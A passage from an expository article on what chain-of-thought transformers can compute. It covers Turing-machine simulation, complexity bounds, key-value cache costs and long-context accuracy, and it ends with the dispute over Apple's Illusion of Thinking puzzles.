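| 4 | start: carry, no write, no move | 0 | 0/4 | 1 | input | carry, 0, right |
| 5 | carry, 0, right | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | input | carry, 0, right |
| 6 | carry, 0, right | 2 | 2/6 | 0 | input | back, 1, left |
| 7 | back, 1, left | 1 | 1/7 | 0 | token 6 | back, 0, left |
| 8 | back, 0, left | 0 | 0/8 | 0 | token 5 | back, 0, left |
| 9 | back, 0, left | −1 | −1/9 | blank | no match | halt |

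At position 7 the tape head is back on cell 1. The input had a 1 there, which the machine has since overwritten. Token 5 wrote on cell 0, token 6 on cell 1 and token 7 on cell 2, so their keys score 0.707, 1 and 0.949 against the hash of cell 1, before the tiny penalties. Attention selects token 6 and returns its symbol, 0. The fraction for cell 1 was 1/5 on the first visit and is 1/7 now, but the hash is the same.

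On its way back, the machine writes to cells 1 and 0 again, putting a 0 in each, so each cell now has two entries in the record. If the machine turned round and started another addition from cell 0, tokens 5 and 9 would both match, and the decoder would select token 9 because it has the smaller penalty.

The machine takes six steps, and the decoder generates one token for each, in addition to the start token. The result, 001, is spread across the tokens that record the latest write to each cell: token 9 for cell 0, token 8 for cell 1 and token 7 for cell 2. Theorem 2 avoids this for machines with an output tape by having the decoder then copy out the answer.

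### Departures from a standard transformer

Merrill and Sabharwal state that Theorem 2 requires strict masking, where a token cannot attend to itself. Language models don't usually work this way. In their version, the current token's key is the hash of the present cell, so without strict masking the token would always match its own query. The problem disappears if each token's key refers to the cell it wrote on before moving, which is why the slides by Chiang and colleagues use ordinary masking. Strict masking therefore seems to be a convenience.

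The hash also requires a change to the normalisation. A standard *pre-norm* transformer normalises the whole vector at a position before each layer uses it. Besides the four entries of the hash, that vector holds the state, the retrieved symbols and other intermediate results, so normalising it would multiply the hash by a factor that can differ between positions, as *The Transformer Cookbook* explains. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume *projected pre-norm*, in which each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix that can pick out the relevant entries before normalising the result. David Chiang had noticed that an earlier version of their paper did not match standard pre-norm transformers. Their proof also normalises several selections separately within one layer, and Chiang showed that k such normalisations can be replaced by k + 1 layers with one each. Projected pre-norm is a small change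 to the architecture, but the models in use don't have it.

Precision is a more serious problem. The theorem allows on the order of log(n + t(n)) bits per number, the same order as in the TC0 bound when t is polynomial, but the constant factor matters in practice. Distinguishing cell k from its neighbour requires resolving a difference of about 1/(2k⁴), which takes roughly 4 log₂ k bits, or about 120 bits for a tape of a billion cells.

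Brösamle and Eckstein checked what happens to the hash when its entries are rounded to standard number formats:

| Number format | Cell at which the search fails | Cell it returns instead |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning | 7 | 6 |
| standard 16-bit | 8 | 7 |
| 32-bit | 61 | 60 |
| 64-bit | 7,875 | 7,874 |

So a model that followed this construction with ordinary 16-bit numbers could misread its tape before the tape head had moved ten cells.

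The shrinking differences also explain why this proof, like that of Pérez and colleagues, needs hard attention. Scaling up the query and key weights would sharpen softmax attention, but Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the scaling factor would have to grow polynomially with context length. No fixed set of weights would then work for every length.

There are other ways for attention to look up a position. *The Transformer Cookbook* compares four, for up to N positions:

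| Encoding of a position | Entries needed | Lead of the right position over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| a separate entry for each position | about N | 1 |
| random vectors, nearly at right angles to each other | proportional to log N | about 1/2 |
| layer-norm hash | constant | shrinks as the positions grow |
| the numbers j and j² | constant | 1 |

The encoding with j and j² works because the score 2qj − j² is highest when j = q. Chiang and colleagues teach this encoding, which uses a short vector and keeps the highest score ahead of the next by a constant margin, but requires numbers as large as N². Merrill and Sabharwal avoid such encodings because layer normalisation prevents a transformer from representing numbers that grow without limit.

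Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction encodes positions in binary, with one entry per bit. Its decoder also writes the tape heads' positions into the text from time to time, so it can recover them later by adding only a few recent moves. The attention scores stay well apart at low precision, and softmax attention is enough. However, the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest context it has to handle, and therefore with the logarithm of the running time. In the other construction, the precision must grow at this rate instead.

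### One transformer for every program

Theorem 2 gives a different decoder for each machine, because the transition table is part of the weights. A language model, by contrast, keeps the same weights and receives its task in the prompt. In principle, a decoder that simulates a universal Turing machine can do this too, but such machines are cumbersome to write out as a network. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a simpler programming language and constructs a single decoder that runs it. For every computable function, there is a finite prompt that makes this decoder compute the function on inputs of any length.

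A program in this language works on two tapes, A and B, whose cells contain 0 or 1. It is a numbered list of instructions of these kinds, with the same ones for tape B as for tape A:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| AL or AR | move the head of tape A one cell left or right |
| A0 or A1 | write 0 or 1 on tape A |
| A! with a number k | go to instruction k if the present cell of tape A holds 0 |
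| A? with a number k | go to instruction k if the present cell of tape A holds 1 |
| # | halt |

A program can be arbitrarily long, so k can be arbitrarily large, but the decoder's vocabulary has only 23 tokens. The prompt therefore gives the distance of each jump in unary. A jump to the instruction three places ahead has three plus signs, and a jump backwards has minus signs.

The chain of thought records what the program does. A move, a write, or a jump whose condition is not met takes one token. If the condition is met, the decoder writes out the jump, which takes two more tokens than the jump's distance. The decoder adds up these entries to find the number of the next instruction, just as it adds up moves to find the position of a tape head. It again uses layer normalisation to divide out the denominators, then uses attention to find the instruction with that number in the prompt.

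Qiu and colleagues encode the input in the same form, as a record of an imaginary program that writes it on tape A, followed by an imaginary jump back to the first instruction. The decoder therefore needs no special mechanism for reading input, but each input bit takes 10 or 12 tokens.

Every weight in this decoder is 0, ½, 1, 2 or 3. Like the separate decoders, it needs on the order of log(n + t(n)) bits of precision. Qiu and colleagues list hard attention and unlimited context as limitations, and say it is an open question whether training would find such a network.

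In theory, generality requires only a modest increase in tokens. If a machine has two tapes and runs for t steps, the number of tokens is proportional to t. For machines with more tapes, it is proportional to t log t, because Qiu and colleagues first convert them to two-tape machines using Hennie and Stearns's 1966 method. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this logarithmic factor because they can build any number of tapes into each decoder's weights.

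These estimates leave out a factor that depends on the program. The translation uses 27 instructions for each state of a two-tape machine, so 100 states become about 2,700 instructions. When the machine moves to a state far away in the instruction list, the decoder writes out the distance in plus or minus signs. A single step can then take more than 2,000 tokens, whereas a decoder built for that machine alone would need one.

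## 2023 and 2024: what each length of reasoning can compute

A decoder that writes one token per step of a Turing machine can solve with t(n) tokens whatever the machine solves in t(n) steps. To find out how much more it might solve, Merrill and Sabharwal reversed the simulation and described Turing machines that imitate a decoder. The combined results are

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

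CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

Here SPACE(s(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve with a number of cells proportional to s(n), not counting its read-only input. The lower bound requires hard attention and a modified normalisation, but the upper bounds hold for log-precision decoders with or without these features.

### Turing machines that imitate a decoder

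The machine used to prove the time bound works much like the software that runs a real language model. It stores the keys of all past tokens on one work tape and their values on another. For each new token, it computes a query, then goes through the key-value pairs and adds each value, weighted by its score, to a running total. Each of the n + t tokens requires going through at most n + t pairs, so each attention head takes at most (n + t)² steps of this loop. The numbers have about log(n + t) bits, so the arithmetic adds only logarithmic factors.

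The power-of-two machine from the first section takes 21,505 steps on 1,024 ones. A decoder that simulates it produces a context of about 22,500 tokens, and a Turing machine that simulates the decoder processes about 254 million pairs of tokens per attention head. Translating from Turing machine to decoder and back roughly squares the running time, and nobody has shown how much of this increase is avoidable.

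The space bound comes from a machine that stores only the tokens the decoder has generated. A single pass lies in TC0 and therefore in L, so the machine can compute the next token from the input and the stored tokens using about log(n + t) cells of working space. It then erases the working space, stores the new token and repeats. This is slow because the machine recomputes every key and value for each new token, but it needs only t cells beyond the working space. The store grows with t because append-only decoding never removes a token.

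### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial lengths

The bounds have different consequences for different numbers of tokens:

| Tokens generated | Enough for | Never enough for anything outside |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | whatever a single pass can do | TC0 |
| proportional to n | all regular languages, and everything a Turing machine solves in linear time | the context-sensitive languages |
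| any polynomial in n | all of P | P |

For logarithmically many tokens, the space bound gives only L, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a problem for which so few tokens would help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lowered the limit to TC0, the class that already contains whatever a transformer can compute in a single pass. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a chain of ten, only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can check them all in parallel by testing whether the decoder would produce each token in a chain after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes all its tests, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The number of candidates is polynomial in n if the chain has about log n tokens, but exponential if it has n.

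A *regular language* is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a decoder can recognise any regular language by generating n + 1 tokens for an input of length n. It writes the automaton's new state after each input symbol, then writes whether the automaton accepts. The current state is always the latest token. To find the next input symbol, the decoder counts the states it has written and looks up the input token at the corresponding position. This lets a decoder track five objects through n rearrangements, which a single pass can't do if TC0 ≠ NC1.

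A decoder that generates linearly many tokens can recognise only *context-sensitive languages*, which are those a machine with linear space can recognise if it is allowed to guess. The time bound also means that such a decoder can't solve anything that takes much more than quadratic time. If it could recognise every *context-free language*, the kind that describes nested structures such as balanced brackets, then a Turing machine could do so in roughly quadratic time. That would be faster than the best general method known in 2023, which took about n^2.37 steps.

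With n^c tokens, a decoder can compute anything a Turing machine can compute in n^c steps, but nothing that takes much longer than n^(2c) steps. The gap between these two bounds disappears when c can be any constant, so decoders with polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They also warn that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

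The exponent can also depend on the choice of machine. An ordinary computer can check in linear time whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another. A Turing machine must move along its tape to reach each piece of data, so it may need n² steps, and the lower bound then gives n² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* avoids this increase by simulating the ordinary computer directly. Its construction needs about n log² n tokens for this problem, although the network's width must grow with log² n.

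### Room for improvement

Merrill and Sabharwal called their lower bound and their space bound "fairly tight". Together, the two bounds imply that TIME(t) lies within SPACE(t), so improving either one would strengthen this result about Turing machines. If decoders with t tokens needed only √t cells, Turing machines could carry out t steps in √t cells. If t tokens were enough for t^1.5 steps, Turing machines could carry out T steps in T^(2/3) cells. The best simulation known in 2023, found by Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant in the 1970s, used t/log t cells for t steps. Improving either bound by more than a logarithmic factor would therefore have been a breakthrough in complexity theory.

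In February 2025 that breakthrough came, from work that had nothing to do with transformers. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ SPACE(√(t log t))

The proof divides a t-step computation into blocks of b steps, each of which depends on only a few earlier blocks. This turns the computation into a tree, which a method by Cook and Mertz can evaluate with about b + (t/b) log b cells. That total is lowest when b is about √(t log t). The method saves memory by recomputing blocks many times instead of storing them. Leaving constants aside, simulating a billion steps takes about 170,000 cells, compared with about 33 million under the older bound.

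The description "fairly tight" is therefore out of date. Someone could now lower the space bound to about √(t log t), or raise the lower bound to about t²/log t steps, without proving anything new about Turing machines. The new theorem alone doesn't improve the space bound, because applying it to the quadratic time bound gives about t cells again. A much stronger improvement would still be a breakthrough. Williams points out that if, for every ε > 0, t^ε cells were enough for t steps, then P ≠ PSPACE would follow. A space bound of t^ε for decoders would have the same consequence.

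The time bounds also show, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that longer chains can solve more problems. A decoder with n tokens can't solve anything that takes much more than n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that Turing machines can solve strictly more problems in n^2.1 steps than in about n², and a decoder with n^2.1 tokens can solve all of those. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) narrowed this gap by proving that r(n)^(1+ε) tokens solve strictly more problems than r(n) tokens, for any reasonable function r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0.

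Their proof uses *padding*. Suppose that decoders can solve no more problems with n^1.5 tokens than with n. Take any problem that a decoder solves with m² tokens on inputs of length m, and add filler symbols to each input until its length N is about m^(4/3). The padded problem takes m² tokens, which is about N^1.5, so by assumption a decoder can solve it with about N tokens. A decoder that receives the original input can write the filler itself and then solve the padded problem, using on the order of m^(4/3) tokens in all. Because this grows more slowly than m^1.5, the assumption applies again, and about m tokens are enough. Repeating the argument extends this result from m² tokens to m³, which contradicts the gap between n and n^2.1.

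Most of the proof is about making a transformer write the filler and then ignore it. Le and colleagues use positional encodings that include the input length, which Merrill and Sabharwal's lower bound doesn't require. Padding doesn't work for chains shorter than the input, so the theorem leaves open whether a few more tokens always help chains that short.

### Circuits and their positional encodings

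Li and colleagues compared the length of a chain with the size of a circuit instead of the running time of a Turing machine. Their decoder keeps the precision constant and lets the width grow with log n, the reverse of Merrill and Sabharwal's. They showed that, for any polynomial T(n), such a decoder can evaluate any circuit of T(n) gates with a number of tokens proportional to T(n).

The decoder writes one token for each gate, a 0 or a 1, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. It gets the next step from the positional encoding, which contains the number of the current position, the type of the next gate, and the positions of that gate's inputs. For example, a circuit for "(not x₁) and x₂" has its inputs at positions 1 and 2. The encoding at position 2 stands for "NOT of position 1", and the one at position 3 for "AND of positions 2 and 3". On the input 01, the decoder writes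 1 for both gates.

Two attention layers retrieve the input values a and b, and a feed-forward network computes

relu(1 − a − c) + relu(a + b + c − 2)

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and c is 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. The positions are in binary, so the vectors can be short. For a million positions, 66 numbers are enough.

This construction uses ordinary softmax attention, and rounding makes it exact. Each wrong position receives the lowest score the number format can represent. The exponential of that score rounds to zero, so all the weight goes to the correct position. The layer-norm hash fails under such rounding.

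Li and colleagues proved that a constant-precision model that answers in a single pass stays within AC0 if it rounds after every addition, so it can't compute parity on long inputs. Repeatedly adding the same number moves a rounded total in one direction until it gets stuck. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 is 256. The total therefore can't alternate between two values to track odd and even. With linearly many tokens, the same kind of model can compute parity, because parity is a regular language. The advantage of a chain of thought at constant precision therefore doesn't depend on any conjecture.

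With polynomially many tokens, these decoders solve exactly the problems in *P/poly*, the class that polynomial-size circuits can solve. This class is larger than Merrill and Sabharwal's P because of the positional encodings. P/poly is non-uniform, meaning that it allows a different circuit for each input length, so it includes some problems that no algorithm can solve. One is to decide, given a string of n ones, whether the n-th computer program halts. The answer for each n is a single bit, so a trivial circuit can contain it. The positional encodings can contain that circuit, although no algorithm could compute them for every n.

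Li and colleagues note that the class shrinks to P if a Turing machine has to generate the weights from n. They defend the non-uniform version on the grounds that developers often build larger models for longer inputs, and that the original GPT design needs more trained parameters for each new position. But they acknowledge that such a model can't learn a task for inputs of every length, because training never sets the encodings of positions it hasn't reached. Their theorem is therefore better evidence about what a chain of thought adds at a given input length than about whether one model can carry out an algorithm at every length.

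### Arithmetic and dynamic programming

Simulating a Turing machine or a circuit produces text that looks nothing like human reasoning. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied chains in ordinary mathematical notation. In their first task, the model evaluates an expression modulo a prime number, carrying out one operation at a time and copying the rest. Modulo 7, a chain might be

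2 × (3 + 6) − 4 = 2 × 2 − 4 = 4 − 4 = 0

They proved that a decoder with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can produce these chains for expressions of any given length. The network's size doesn't depend on the maximum length, though its weights may. Four layers are enough for systems of linear equations modulo a prime, where the chain eliminates one variable at a time. Without a chain, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answers for problems of every size, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

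These chains are longer than necessary because the decoder copies the unfinished part of the problem onto each new line. Each line therefore contains everything needed to continue, but for arithmetic, the total length can grow with the square of the expression's length. The copying also requires access to the previous line, and Feng and colleagues proved that a recurrent network of constant size can't produce chains in this format.

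They extended the result to *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and reusing the answers. For example, edit distance is the minimum cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing symbols. The algorithm fills in a table with one entry for each pair of prefixes of the two strings, computing each entry from at most three earlier ones. A chain of thought can list the entries in the order they are computed. The theorem covers problems with polynomially many entries if each entry depends on a fixed number of input symbols and earlier entries, and if small feed-forward networks can approximate the required functions. One limitation is that the decoder in this proof feeds vectors back to itself rather than tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

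### Trained models with and without intermediate steps

Both groups also trained small transformers. Feng and colleagues used four tasks, each at three levels of difficulty:

| Task | Sizes |
|---|---|
| evaluate an arithmetic expression | 4, 5 or 6 operators |
| solve a system of linear equations | 3, 4 or 5 variables |
| find the length of the longest increasing subsequence | 50, 80 or 100 numbers |
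| compute the edit distance between two strings | average length 12, 16 or 20 |

Each dataset had a million training examples and 100,000 test examples. Three-layer models trained to write out the steps were almost perfect on all four tasks at every problem size. Solving five equations in five variables required them to generate about 500 tokens without an error. Models with three to five layers trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, and their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got larger.

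The theorems don't predict failure on problems this small. The direct models may have failed because their task was harder to learn. They also received less information, since their training examples contained only the answers, while the other models' examples also included every intermediate result.

Li and colleagues designed a control for this second problem. Besides models that answered directly and models that wrote a chain of thought, they trained models with "hints", which learned to output the intermediate results at successive input positions but never read them back. These models therefore still had to compute the answer in a single pass. All the models used vectors of 512 numbers and trained for a million steps on batches of 64 new examples.

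On the task of composing rearrangements of five objects, models without a chain of thought were mostly about 20% accurate, even when trained with hints. That is no better than guessing one of five numbers. Models with a chain of thought solved the task well. On addition modulo 7, shallow models with hints did well on inputs of moderate length, though a chain of thought still helped on longer ones. Addition modulo 7 lies in TC0, so it has a shallow parallel solution, which composing rearrangements is thought to lack.

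The other two tasks gave similar results. The first was to square a number repeatedly modulo a prime. Cryptographers believe this has no parallel shortcut under certain conditions, though the experiment used numbers below 1,000 and didn't fully meet them. With a chain of thought, one layer was enough. The second task was to evaluate a given Boolean circuit, which is a P-complete problem. The chain of thought gave a large advantage, especially in shallow models.

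In these experiments, a chain counted as correct only if the model predicted every token in it. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each input length and tested it at that length. Feng and colleagues instead trained a three-layer model on arithmetic with 1 to 15 operators, and it still performed well on longer problems with 16, 17 and 18. In a separate test, they left out an intermediate step and corrupted a token in 30% of the training examples, and the model still reached more than 95% accuracy.

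## Why the context grows with running time, and what that costs

In all of these results, the context grows by definition, because decoding only appends tokens. Starting from n input tokens, the context holds n + k tokens after k passes, or n + T if the decoder writes one token for each of a machine's T steps. But this doesn't show that the old tokens are still useful, or that the decoder had to write so many.

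### Whether the decoder needs its old tokens

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the decoder needs its old tokens because the latest write to a cell may lie any number of tokens back. Most of them are out of date, since each cell has only one latest write. When the power-of-two machine finishes on 1,024 ones, at most 1,025 of its 21,505 tokens hold a current symbol. The decoder still needs the others because it locates the tape head by averaging all the moves so far. In the worked example that adds 1 to a binary number, token 9 overwrites what token 5 wrote on cell 0. But token 5 also records a move to the right, and without it the decoder would place the head on cell −2 instead of −1.

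This dependence comes from the construction. A decoder could instead write out the machine's whole configuration from time to time and read only from the latest copy onward. It would then no longer need the earlier tokens, but append-only decoding would still keep them, and the copies would make the context even longer.

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary computers, which overwrite memory and free the space a function used once it returns. The paper measures the difference on the PSPACE-complete problem from the first section, formulas with "for all" and "there exists". The usual algorithm tries each variable as true and then as false. It needs only the branch it is working on, but a complete record contains every branch. For ten variables, the longest complete record had 151,661 tokens. Erasing finished branches kept the context to at most 649 tokens.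 On ordinary satisfiability problems with ten variables, the reduction was smaller, from 13,804 tokens to 2,507.

### How many tokens a hard problem requires

A cleverer decoder might solve the same problem with far fewer tokens than a step-by-step simulation. Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound limits how far this can go. Suppose that every Turing machine needs at least τ steps to solve some problem on inputs of length n, and that a decoder solves it with t tokens. A Turing machine can imitate the decoder in at most L · (n² + t²) steps, where L stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. The imitation solves the problem too, so it can't take fewer than τ steps:

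τ ≤ L · (n² + t²)

t ≥ √(τ/L − n²)

If τ is far above n², the last term is negligible, and the decoder needs about √τ tokens or more, up to logarithmic factors. For example, a problem that takes n⁴ steps takes a trillion steps on an input of length 1,000, so the decoder needs roughly a million tokens or more. If τ is close to n² or below it, the bound gives no useful minimum for the number of tokens.

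The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that there are problems requiring far more than n² time, and some are fairly natural. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board takes time exponential in n, so a decoder needs exponentially many tokens for it.

The simulation uses τ tokens, far more than this minimum of √τ. For the trillion-step problem, the true requirement could be anywhere from about a million tokens to a trillion. The gap comes from attention, which lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones. This means t tokens involve about t²/2 comparisons, and the bound holds even if every comparison advances the computation. In the simulation hardly any do, because all the comparisons for one token serve only to look up a few symbols and take one step. Nobody has found a general way to use the extra comparisons, or proved that there is none.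 For simulations that write out every step, Yang and colleagues are right that an ordinary chain of thought requires a context proportional to T, but the minimum proven for chains of thought in general is only the square root.

The bound also leaves out memory. Proving that a problem needs a long context but little memory requires proving that it takes a long time to solve even though it can be solved in little space, and few such proofs are known. Most researchers expect that the formulas in Yang and colleagues' work require exponential time. But decoders with polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P, so a proof that these formulas need more than polynomially many tokens would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. For now, the most extreme contrasts between context and memory depend on a conjecture or on the choice of a particular algorithm.

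### The Tower of Hanoi

Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes many moves, but each position is short to write down. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves. A position takes only N symbols to write down, one for the peg of each disk, because the disks on a peg must be in order of size.

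A simple procedure produces the shortest solution. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going round in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The player therefore has to remember only the position and whether the next move is odd or even. The last column uses the estimate of ten tokens per move from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*:

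| Disks | Moves | Symbols in a position | Tokens to list the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 12 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 13 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 10,485,750 |

The solution for 20 disks is long but not hard to find. Each move can be worked out without the earlier ones. If a move's number in binary ends in k zeros, that move shifts disk k + 1. Move 524,288 is a 1 followed by 19 zeros, so it shifts disk 20, the largest. The context gets so long because the puzzle requires the complete list of moves.

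Other problems have short solutions that are hard to find. In Blocks World, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The number of moves needed grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, but Lawsen points out that finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard. A decoder that searches for that sequence by trial and error writes out its failed attempts, and they stay in the context alongside the solution.

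So the length of the context reflects how many steps a method takes, including dead ends. It reflects the difficulty of the problem only to the extent that no faster method exists. Neither the number of steps nor the difficulty of the problem is much help in predicting whether the individual steps will be hard for a trained model.

### Computation and memory

The k-th generated token reads n + k tokens, counting itself. Over a run of T tokens, each attention head therefore processes

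(n + 1) + (n + 2) + … + (n + T) = nT + T(T + 1)/2

pairs of tokens, or about nT + T²/2. With a short prompt, 10,000 tokens take about 50 million pairs, and a million tokens take about 500 billion. A hundred times as many tokens require ten thousand times as many pairs.

The keys and values that real systems store for past tokens make up the *key-value cache*. Each token adds

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

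where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2025, has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With 16-bit numbers, this makes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token.

| Qwen3-32B | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per attention head, whole run | 50 million | 500 billion |
| Key-value cache | 2.6 GB | 262 GB |
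| Attention work for the next token, compared with the rest of the pass | about a third | about 33 times |

The model's weights take up about 66 GB, so at a million tokens the cache would be four times as large as the model. That figure is an extrapolation, since Qwen3-32B's context is limited to about 131,000 tokens. In the last row, each earlier token adds about 2 million arithmetic operations over all layers and heads, while everything else in the pass takes about 64 billion. At roughly 30,000 tokens, the operations for earlier tokens add up to as many as the rest of the pass.

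At ten tokens per move, the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi would fill a cache of 2.7 terabytes. The position itself fits in four bytes.

Storing only the tokens, as in the proof of the space bound, would take a few megabytes per million tokens. But the model would then have to recompute everything for each new token, which would raise the number of token pairs from about T²/2 to about T³/6.

Users rarely see these costs directly, because providers usually charge a fixed price per token. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that, of several open models tested on a small NVIDIA computer, some took about twice as long to generate tokens late in a long context as early ones. For the largest open-weight models, the paper estimates that late tokens could cost up to seven times as much as early ones.

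### Cheaper forms of attention

Developers have found several ways to shrink the key-value cache. Qwen3-32B has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if every query head had its own. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, compresses the keys and values of each token into 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and 16-bit numbers, that comes to about 70 KB per token, or 70 GB per million tokens, although the model has about twenty times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. These methods reduce the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the context.

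DeepSeek-V3.2 also uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only 2,048 selected earlier tokens. The computation in the main attention then grows with T instead of T². However, a smaller component scores every earlier token to make the selection, so a T² term remains, with a smaller constant factor. The cache also has to keep every token, since any of them might be selected later.

| Method | Attention work over T tokens | Cache |
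|---|---|---|
| Full attention | T²/2 | proportional to T |
| Shared or compressed keys and values | T²/2 | proportional to T, with a smaller constant |
| Selection of k earlier tokens | kT, plus a cheaper search of order T² | proportional to T |
| A window of the last w tokens in every layer | wT | proportional to w |

Only the last method stops the cache from growing, and it loses information. In a model with d layers and a window of w tokens, the next token can depend on at most roughly the last dw tokens, so the model can't use a symbol written before that. Developers therefore usually combine windowed layers with layers that attend to the whole context. OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate between the two, which roughly halves the growth of the cache.

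In the Turing machine simulation, sparse attention would suit the search for the latest write to a cell, which needs a single token, but not the calculation of the tape head's position, which averages over all tokens.

Attention that uses less computation also makes it less likely that √τ tokens are enough, because the square root comes from the quadratic amount of work. If a model does only about k units of work per token, it does about kt units over t tokens, so a problem that takes τ steps on an ordinary computer needs at least about τ/k tokens.

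### Accuracy in long contexts

The theorems assume that attention finds the right token however long the context is, but trained models are less reliable. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input got longer, though the input stayed well within the lengths they were supposed to handle. Performance dropped similarly when the relevant material was placed directly before the question. Longer inputs therefore seem to hurt performance even when the relevant information is easy to find.

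Newer models have improved on simple retrieval. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models score near the maximum on RULER, the standard long-context test, but not on OOLONG, which requires combining information from across a text. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including some with similar scores on recall tests, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It found that state tracking, the ability that simulating a machine relies on most, declined significantly as inputs grew longer.

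*General Decision Models* (2026) found declines at much shorter lengths. On the LongBench tests, Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options, was 93.5% accurate at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% accurate at around 20,000. The longer examples are different questions and may be harder. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens, and all three models made the least use of evidence in the middle of the context.

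A long context hurts performance more when the task is hard. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several frontier models did well on easier versions of 128,000-token tasks, but the performance of all of them collapsed as the tasks got harder. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that in long searches for information, four leading models gave up or gave uncertain wrong answers long before they had filled their context windows. They continued searching when methods were used to keep the context shorter.

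Most of these tests use long inputs, whereas a chain of thought is text that the model wrote and may contain its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of length from the effect of the model's own mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Apart from the dictionary, the model needed only the latest total. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

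Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every mistake, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell further, including in larger models. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes. Given many words in a single turn, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.

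Even a constant error rate becomes a problem in a long enough run. If each step is correct with probability p, and the model never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that is 693 steps. To have an even chance of completing the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves.

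### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, the Tower of Hanoi became the subject of a public argument about whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) had used it as one of four puzzles to test models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models tried larger and larger versions of each puzzle, with 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, with plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

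Lawsen replied on 10 June that the experiments had mostly measured limits on output. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment. At ten tokens per move, a list of moves for more than 12 or 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens. Some models had written that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

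Lawsen also found a plain error in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had counted the models' answers as failures.

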